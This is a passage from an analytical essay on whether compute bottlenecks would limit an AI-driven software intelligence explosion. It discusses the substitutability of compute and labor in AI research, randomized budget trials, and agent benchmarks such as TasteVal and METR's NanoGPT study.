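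| σ | ρ | Ceiling, equal shares | Ceiling, compute share ⅔ | Labor for half the equal-share ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 | ×1 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7 | 2.8 | ×17 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 7.6 | ×14,000 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 | 58 | ×280 billion |

If ρ is −0.1, the ceiling exists but no lab would get near it, whereas at −0.4 a lab would come close soon after automation.

Epoch AI concluded that with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, a software intelligence explosion would end by the time efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson wasn't sure how they got this figure, but the condition for acceleration gives a similar one. With compute fixed and AI labor growing in proportion to A, progress accelerates only while r · ε_L exceeds 1. If labor's share, ε_L, starts at 0.5, r must be above 2. At ρ = −0.4, a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers labor's share to 0.28, so r must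 then be above 3.5. For any r below 3.5, which includes nearly every estimate, the acceleration would have ended by then or never started.

### Why a lab might differ from a factory

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, well above the manufacturing value. His main reason is that economic estimates of ρ imply ceilings on research speed that seem too low. He had heard that these estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit research to between 2 and 100 times its current speed. He finds a limit below 10 implausible and doubts even one below 30. An unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could improve every part of the software, design better experiments, run them at smaller scales and stop them early, whereas a washing machine factory has few comparable options.

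The bound on ρ depends on compute's share as well as the ceiling. With equal shares, a ceiling of at least 10 requires ρ above −0.3. If compute's share is two thirds, the same ceiling requires ρ above −0.18. Anyone who accepts both Davidson's ceiling and Ho and Whitfill's share should therefore put σ even closer to 1 than Davidson does.

The five interviews don't fit Davidson's range very well. If labor and compute have equal shares, 900 times the labor would make research 10 times faster at ρ = −0.2 and 30 times faster at ρ = 0. Researcher 2's answer of 3.3 times implies a ρ of −0.56, or −0.35 after the adjustment for training compute. Davidson could fairly reply that the interviewees imagined copies of existing staff, while his limit applies to researchers far better than any human.

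Another of Davidson's reasons is labor quality, which factory data miss just as the labs' price data do. He mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. If that is right, quality matters a great deal, but it may matter as extra labor rather than as a replacement for compute. In the CES function, making each researcher as productive as a hundred raises L a hundredfold but does not change the ceiling. Better researchers raise the ceiling only if they get more out of each experiment, which would also make compute more useful.

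Davidson also argues that a lab needs only one route to better AI that doesn't require much compute. It might improve the software that lets a model use tools, for instance, or generate better training data. The lab would shift its researchers to whichever route had the highest σ. Some of these routes are short, however. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if low-level chip code already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, researchers can only double it. They also consider a model that needs two processes whose compute costs add up:

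1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both processes cost the same today and AI researchers can improve only the second, total efficiency can at most double, even if the second becomes free. A lab could make rapid progress on the second process and then stall.

His most extreme case is an infinite number of AI researchers doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so that labor replaces compute completely. He offers it only to show that no ceiling is absolute. The example is still strange, because those researchers would themselves run on chips and use vastly more compute than the experiment they replaced.

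### Time to reorganize

Estimates of σ usually rise when economists allow firms more time to adjust. Davidson explains this with a hypothesis from Charles Jones. In the short run, a firm with many new workers has to use its existing methods, which need a certain amount of equipment per worker. Over time it finds methods that suit its new mix of inputs, and σ approaches 1. Davidson adds that AI researchers who think very quickly might make this adjustment in days or weeks instead of decades.

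The long-run evidence is weaker than it seems. The Cobb-Douglas function describes long-run growth well largely because the shares of labor and capital have been fairly stable. But the shares would also be stable with a σ well below 1 if technology steadily raised the productivity of labor, for the same reason that a constant spending ratio at a lab is consistent with any σ.

Fast thinking would not necessarily make the reorganization fast either, because finding research methods that use less compute is itself research. Suppose AI researchers develop a new way to predict large-model performance from tiny runs. To know whether it works, someone has to train large models and compare their performance with the predictions. The chips limit how quickly that training can finish, however fast the researchers think. Douglas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that changes that help at small scales can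 hurt at larger ones, and that teams have to keep doing big runs to avoid drifting toward methods that won't scale.

The interviews give a little evidence on adjustment time, since three researchers gave estimates for more than one period. Researchers 1 and 5 estimated a larger speed-up over longer periods, as Jones's hypothesis would predict, but researcher 4 estimated a smaller one. Researcher 4 may have expected easy improvements to run out, which would lower the speed-up over ten years whatever the value of σ.

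### Running the formula backwards

The strongest objection to a low σ appeared in the comments on Davidson's essay. With equal initial shares, the CES function is symmetric in labor and compute, so if ρ is −0.4, an unlimited amount of either can speed up research only about sixfold while the other is fixed. But the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. Under those assumptions, nearly all of that growth would have been useless without more researchers.

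Labor has also grown, by perhaps three or four orders of magnitude, so checking the objection requires a calculation. If labor grew by 3.5 orders of magnitude and compute by 8, starting from equal shares in 2012, then at ρ = −0.4 compute's elasticity would have fallen from 0.5 to about 0.016 today. A cost-minimizing lab would then spend under 2% of its research budget on compute, but OpenAI spent 59–75% in 2024. Even at ρ = −0.2, the predicted share is only 11%.

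We can also assume equal shares today and work backwards. At ρ = −0.4, labor's elasticity in 2012 would have been 0.016, so hiring more researchers would hardly have helped. That is harder to rule out, since compute was very scarce then, but it would be odd if the shares had become equal just as people began to debate the question.

This seems to me a convincing case against a constant σ of 0.7 between researchers and raw compute.

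But this depends on compute having stayed as useful relative to researchers as it was in 2012. If experiments are informative only when they are close in size to the largest models, most of the extra compute went into making each experiment bigger.

Davidson made this reply in the same discussion, guessing that the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run has stayed about constant or fallen a little over the past decade, while labor has grown about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality. If ρ = −0.4 and compute's elasticity started at 0.5, the elasticity would then have risen to 0.72, which is within the range of OpenAI's spending shares. So a low σ for near-frontier experiments is compatible with the historical record, although a low σ for raw compute is not.

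Davidson's essay also contains an argument against that version. He notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. But progress may depend on how many experiments each leading lab can run, and labs have increased their budgets enormously. A lab that used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still afford 500 experiments at a thousandth of the model's size, for half the cost of the model.

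Another thought experiment from the comments imagines a company with OpenAI's chips but much worse staff. Its employees think a tenth as fast as OpenAI's, and the best of them is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If such a company would make progress ten times more slowly, it would be surprising for the gains from better staff to stop at exactly OpenAI's level. Under the CES function, however, these gains shrink gradually. At ρ = −0.4 with equal shares, a tenth of the labor makes research 4.1 times slower, and ten times the labor makes it 2.4 times faster. Someone who believes in a low σ has to accept that the slow company would have more chips than it could use well. That is not obviously wrong, though the company could still use the chips to search automatically through many network designs.

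All these arguments apply a single value of σ across many orders of magnitude. According to Davidson, economists often estimate it from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold. With equal shares, doubling labor raises research effort by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 41% if ρ is 0. Increasing labor a millionfold raises research effort 5.6-fold in the first case and a thousandfold in the second. Factory data can barely distinguish the two functions, so we can't use it to determine which, if either, would describe a lab with a million times the labor.

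## Randomized budgets and AI agents as research labor

A real lab could measure the effects of compute and staff by randomly choosing which teams get more chips and which get more staff. This would avoid the two worst problems of the historical record. Researchers could also check the results, which they can't do with answers about a hypothetical lab with a million times the labor.

Randomizing research budgets would address both collinearity and endogeneity. If every combination of inputs goes to the same number of teams, compute and labor are uncorrelated. Assigning the budgets by lottery also gives chips to promising and unpromising projects alike. Differences in talent between teams would still make the results noisier, but they wouldn't systematically make either input look more productive than it is.

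### What to randomize

Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much innovation they achieve. If ten times the compute made progress 4.6 times as fast, λε_K would be 0.67, and the estimate wouldn't depend on wages, chip prices or leaked accounts. But this design holds labor fixed and can't separate λ from ε_K, so Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of both compute and labor.

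Ho and Whitfill also want to test how well results from small training runs carry over to large ones. For example, a lab could try 20 changes to a training recipe at several small sizes, then train a larger final model with each change and find the smallest size at which it could have identified the best changes. It could then repeat this with final models 100 times as large.

Raw compute would be the right input for estimating σ if the smallest reliable test stayed the same size, while near-frontier experiments would be the right input if it also grew 100-fold. Barnett's catalog suggests something in between, but it doesn't measure the compute that researchers need, as this test would.

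### A trial with four arms

In a full trial, every team would start from the same recipe for training a small language model and try to reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The organizers would randomly assign each team to one of four groups: the baseline, more compute, more labor, or more of both. After a month, they would retrain models with each team's best recipe and record G, the log of the factor by which the team had reduced the training compute.

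If the month is short enough that improvements hardly get harder to find, G is proportional to F^λ. The test of σ is the interaction of the log outcomes:

ln G(both) − ln G(compute) − ln G(labor) + ln G(baseline)

This is the earlier three-team comparison in logs, with a baseline arm added. It is zero under Cobb-Douglas for any λ and any shares, positive if the inputs are complements and negative if they are substitutes. Suppose the inputs have equal shares, λ is 1 and the baseline teams achieve a G of 0.02. Teams with ten times as much of both inputs then achieve 0.20 for any σ. Teams with ten times as much of only one input achieve 0.063 if σ is 1 and 0.036 if σ is 0.5.

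The next table gives the interaction for other values of σ, and the number of teams needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. The number of teams is calculated assuming that log G has a standard deviation of 0.5 among teams in the same arm.

| σ | Interaction, inputs ×2 | Teams per arm | Interaction, inputs ×10 | Teams per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 565 | 1.11 | 7 |
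| 0.7 | 0.05 | 2,980 | 0.55 | 27 |
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | −0.06 | 2,200 | −0.63 | 20 |

Detecting an interaction from doubled budgets would take thousands of comparable teams, which no lab has, but a trial with a few dozen might be possible. If λ were 0.5 instead of 1, every interaction would be half as large, so the trial would need four times as many teams.

Even with random assignment, a trial that runs too long can bias the estimate of σ, because the best-supplied teams use up the easy improvements first. With β = 1 and baseline teams that raise efficiency by 10%, a tenfold trial would give an interaction of −0.13 even if σ were 1. The organizers could avoid this by comparing how long teams take to reach the same improvement, since all teams then pass through the same levels of A.

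Leaks between teams instead lower the estimated σ. If each team also benefits from a shared pool of ideas worth as much as the average team's own progress, a true σ of 1 gives an interaction of 0.31, which would suggest a σ of about 0.8. Poor coordination can raise the estimate. If no team, however large, can work more than five times as fast as the baseline, the interaction is −0.69 and the inputs look like good substitutes. This cap is Trammell's limit on parallel work, and it would mainly affect the arm with more of both inputs.

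### Hiring agents instead of people

Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in such a trial as a cheaper substitute for human labor. The organizers can set the amount of labor by limiting the agents' tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Copies of one model also have the same skills, and the organizers can keep them apart so that they don't share ideas.

Ten times the tokens could mean ten agents working in parallel or one agent that thinks ten times as long before each experiment. A lab's elasticities may differ between the two, so a trial would have to use one or test both.

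Large trials with agents are already practical. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each run used eight H200 chips and lasted up to eight days. About that many runs, split into four arms of 38, would be enough for every tenfold row in the table if agents' results were no noisier than assumed there. But Prime Intellect compared models and did not vary the number of chips.

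### More thinking with the same chip

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose and interpret experiments. The tested model describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out, so the tested model's programming skill has little effect on the results. The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. Each run can use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

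The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, had at least two of them attempt each task under the same limits, and used the best attempt as the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the chip time the baseline needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed. A model with a multiplier of 2 reaches that score in half the baseline's time on the same chip.

To test the effect of more thinking, the researchers ran Claude Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort. They added a fourth setting, Super-Think, in which the model can't sit idle until it has generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment has ended.

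| Setting | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Experiments cancelled per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 | 0.39–0.93 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.97 | 0.58–1.81 | 0.35 |
| Max | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.25 |
| Super-Think | 2.11 | 1.47–2.96 | 3.40 |

The last column suggests how thinking might replace compute. In Super-Think, before an experiment, the model often wrote down a numerical prediction and stated what result would make it stop early. Human experts cancelled even more experiments, about 5.4 per run.

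The step from max to Super-Think is smaller than it looks. In a comparison restricted to six tasks, Super-Think was 1.38 times as efficient as max (interval 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no improvement) and cost 53% more in total. Efficiency therefore rose roughly as the 0.76 power of spending. The exponent on thinking alone must be lower, because thinking is only part of the cost and so rose by more than 53%.

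These results concern only the return to labor, because Jaffe and Sherburn gave every run the same chip and 40 hours. If returns to thinking eventually flattened, that could be because experiments had become the bottleneck or because further thought about the same results was worth less.

They did recalculate the multipliers as if every run had ended earlier. The multiplier for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at any cutoff of 10 hours or more. But the models had planned for 40 hours, and with a 10-hour budget they might have chosen smaller experiments from the start. Estimating σ would require running each of the low and Super-Think settings with one chip and with ten.

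The interval around 1.38 implies that results vary by about 1.0 in logs between runs, twice the value assumed in the table above, so the trial would need about 105 runs per arm to detect a σ of 0.7. An Opus 5.5 run costs $282 on average, of which up to $100 is for the chip. If the two inputs rose tenfold in the relevant arms, the trial would cost about $650,000. With human experts, at $9,123 per run, it would cost about $21 million and require more than 2,300 people. Adding tasks would probably help more than repeating the same ones, because results differ greatly between tasks.

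### Judgment as extra labor or better compute

Jaffe and Sherburn treat good judgment as a multiplier on compute rather than as extra labor. When σ is below 1, better judgment can raise the ceiling on research effort only if it multiplies compute. Their data fit both interpretations because every run used one chip.

They use their interpretation to revise Cunningham and colleagues' calculation of when AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which is equivalent to about 15% more experiment compute per point. At that rate, if AI did all the research, progress would sustain its own acceleration for η above about 0.21, near the middle of the 0.15–0.3 range Cunningham and colleagues use.

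If people still received a third of research spending, η would have to be in the upper half of that range. If experiments took more than about 30% of spending, no value in the range would be enough, and OpenAI's accounts for 2024 suggest that experiments took well over that share. The calculation also assumes that judgment improves as quickly at the frontier as on one chip, which nobody has tested.

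### When chips and tokens rise together

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, studied spending on the NanoGPT speedrun. Human contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes since May 2024. METR asked six models to improve a training recipe that took 86 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and on 32 H100 chips.

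METR calls its measure the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same improvement. METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work involved.

Two older models made no real progress, and the other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best run made training about 1.5% faster. The horizons depend heavily on how much people are assumed to spend to make training 1% faster. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300, which falls to $120 if people need only $1,000 per 1% and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000.

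The study doesn't reveal σ, or even the separate return to labor, because spending on tokens and chips rose together within each run. METR had also tried giving agents 8 chips instead of 32. With 32, the agents used tokens about twice as fast and seemed to attempt slightly more ambitious experiments. More compute therefore came with more labor, as it did in the labs' own history. A trial would need separate limits on tokens and chip time to distinguish their effects.

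Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, but compute was only about 7% of the two human contributors' costs. The humans each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on compute and produced 25 records between them. The 7% figure uses METR's estimate of about 24 hours of work per record at $150 per hour.

If agents are much cheaper than people relative to chips, we'd expect the higher compute share with a σ below 1. But this explanation assumes that agents economize on chips, and METR thinks they probably ran experiments inefficiently because the chips were always available. One of the human contributors said the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute.

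Some of the apparent gains METR measured were luck, and disappeared when it reran the recipes at least 40 times. In a trial, teams with more chips can test more variants and so get more lucky scores, and without fresh tests the organizers would credit that luck to compute. METR also found that the human labor needed for a 1% improvement hardly changed as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which implies a β near 0 over that range. The growing difficulty of finding improvements might therefore matter little in a short NanoGPT trial, although METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

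### From small models to a frontier lab

Even a successful trial on NanoGPT might find a σ that doesn't apply to frontier labs, because experiments near full size could hardly be scarce in such a trial. METR's agents had enough chip time for about 20,000 full-size training runs, while a frontier lab can't run even a handful of extra ones. The organizers could make the trial more realistic by allowing experiments only on small models and then judging the recipes on a much larger one.

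The runs also last only a few days, so if Jones is right that σ rises as firms adjust, they will underestimate its long-run value.

Clear scores may make the return to labor look too high. In four TasteVal tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the validation data, so the models had to find their own ways to measure progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. It's unclear how less reliable feedback would affect σ.

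Agents may also do a different kind of research from people. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", and this kind of tuning needs an experiment for almost every idea. Agents that work this way would probably need more compute than researchers who invent new designs. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. But the human experts' submissions didn't either, so the lack of invention may be partly due to the short tasks on one chip.

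Keeping teams apart prevents leaks, but it also removes a benefit of compute. At a lab, one team's large experiment can save ten other teams from repeating it. An isolated team's results would leave out this benefit and so understate how much the whole lab gains from more chips.

### Doubts about experiments

One reader of Ho and Whitfill's article liked the idea of experiments but doubted that they were feasible. The reader also found it hard to see what data the experiments would add to existing machine learning research. This second objection seems weak. Papers often compare methods, but they rarely compare randomly assigned research budgets, and they usually leave out failed experiments.

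The reader would prefer to study the real tasks that AI must automate and the obstacles to doing so, such as difficulty learning from little data, generalizing, and continuing to learn on the job. This might show when AI could replace researchers. But we'd still need to know how much faster progress would be if AI replaced them and the supply of chips stayed the same.

Ho and Whitfill themselves caution that testing whether a method works at frontier scale takes a frontier training run, which very few organizations can afford. The 20-change test described above would take 20 such runs. They also warn that researchers might interpret good experimental data with a flawed model. For instance, even a precise estimate of σ from a tenfold trial would apply to a thousandfold increase in labor only if σ stays constant.

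### What labs could report without a trial

Labs could provide much of the missing information from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues ask for annual spending on researchers, experiment compute and research inference compute. These figures would give each input's elasticity if labs minimize costs. They would also like experiment compute broken down by research area. If staff costs were broken down the same way, economists could compare areas that use very different mixes of inputs at the same date.

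They would like each lab to publish its total R&D spending along with its own price index, since compute prices fall quickly while wages don't. They would also like to see the training compute of models released since 2024, which would improve estimates of A, and the share of technical advances that AI produced, which would give a rough idea of how much the agents contribute.

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider making such reports mandatory. Companies would send governments and outside auditors reports in a standard format that include how they divide R&D spending among people, experiments and AI labor. Existing rules either don't adequately cover AI systems that companies use for their own research or don't specify what to measure, and voluntary reports are uneven. Labs might give auditors figures that they wouldn't show competitors, although other economists then couldn't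 check the results.

Neither proposal includes a request for records of when and why each team's budget changed. Labs probably already have many of these records, because they have to schedule their chips. Some budget changes, such as those caused by late deliveries, would be nearly as good as random.
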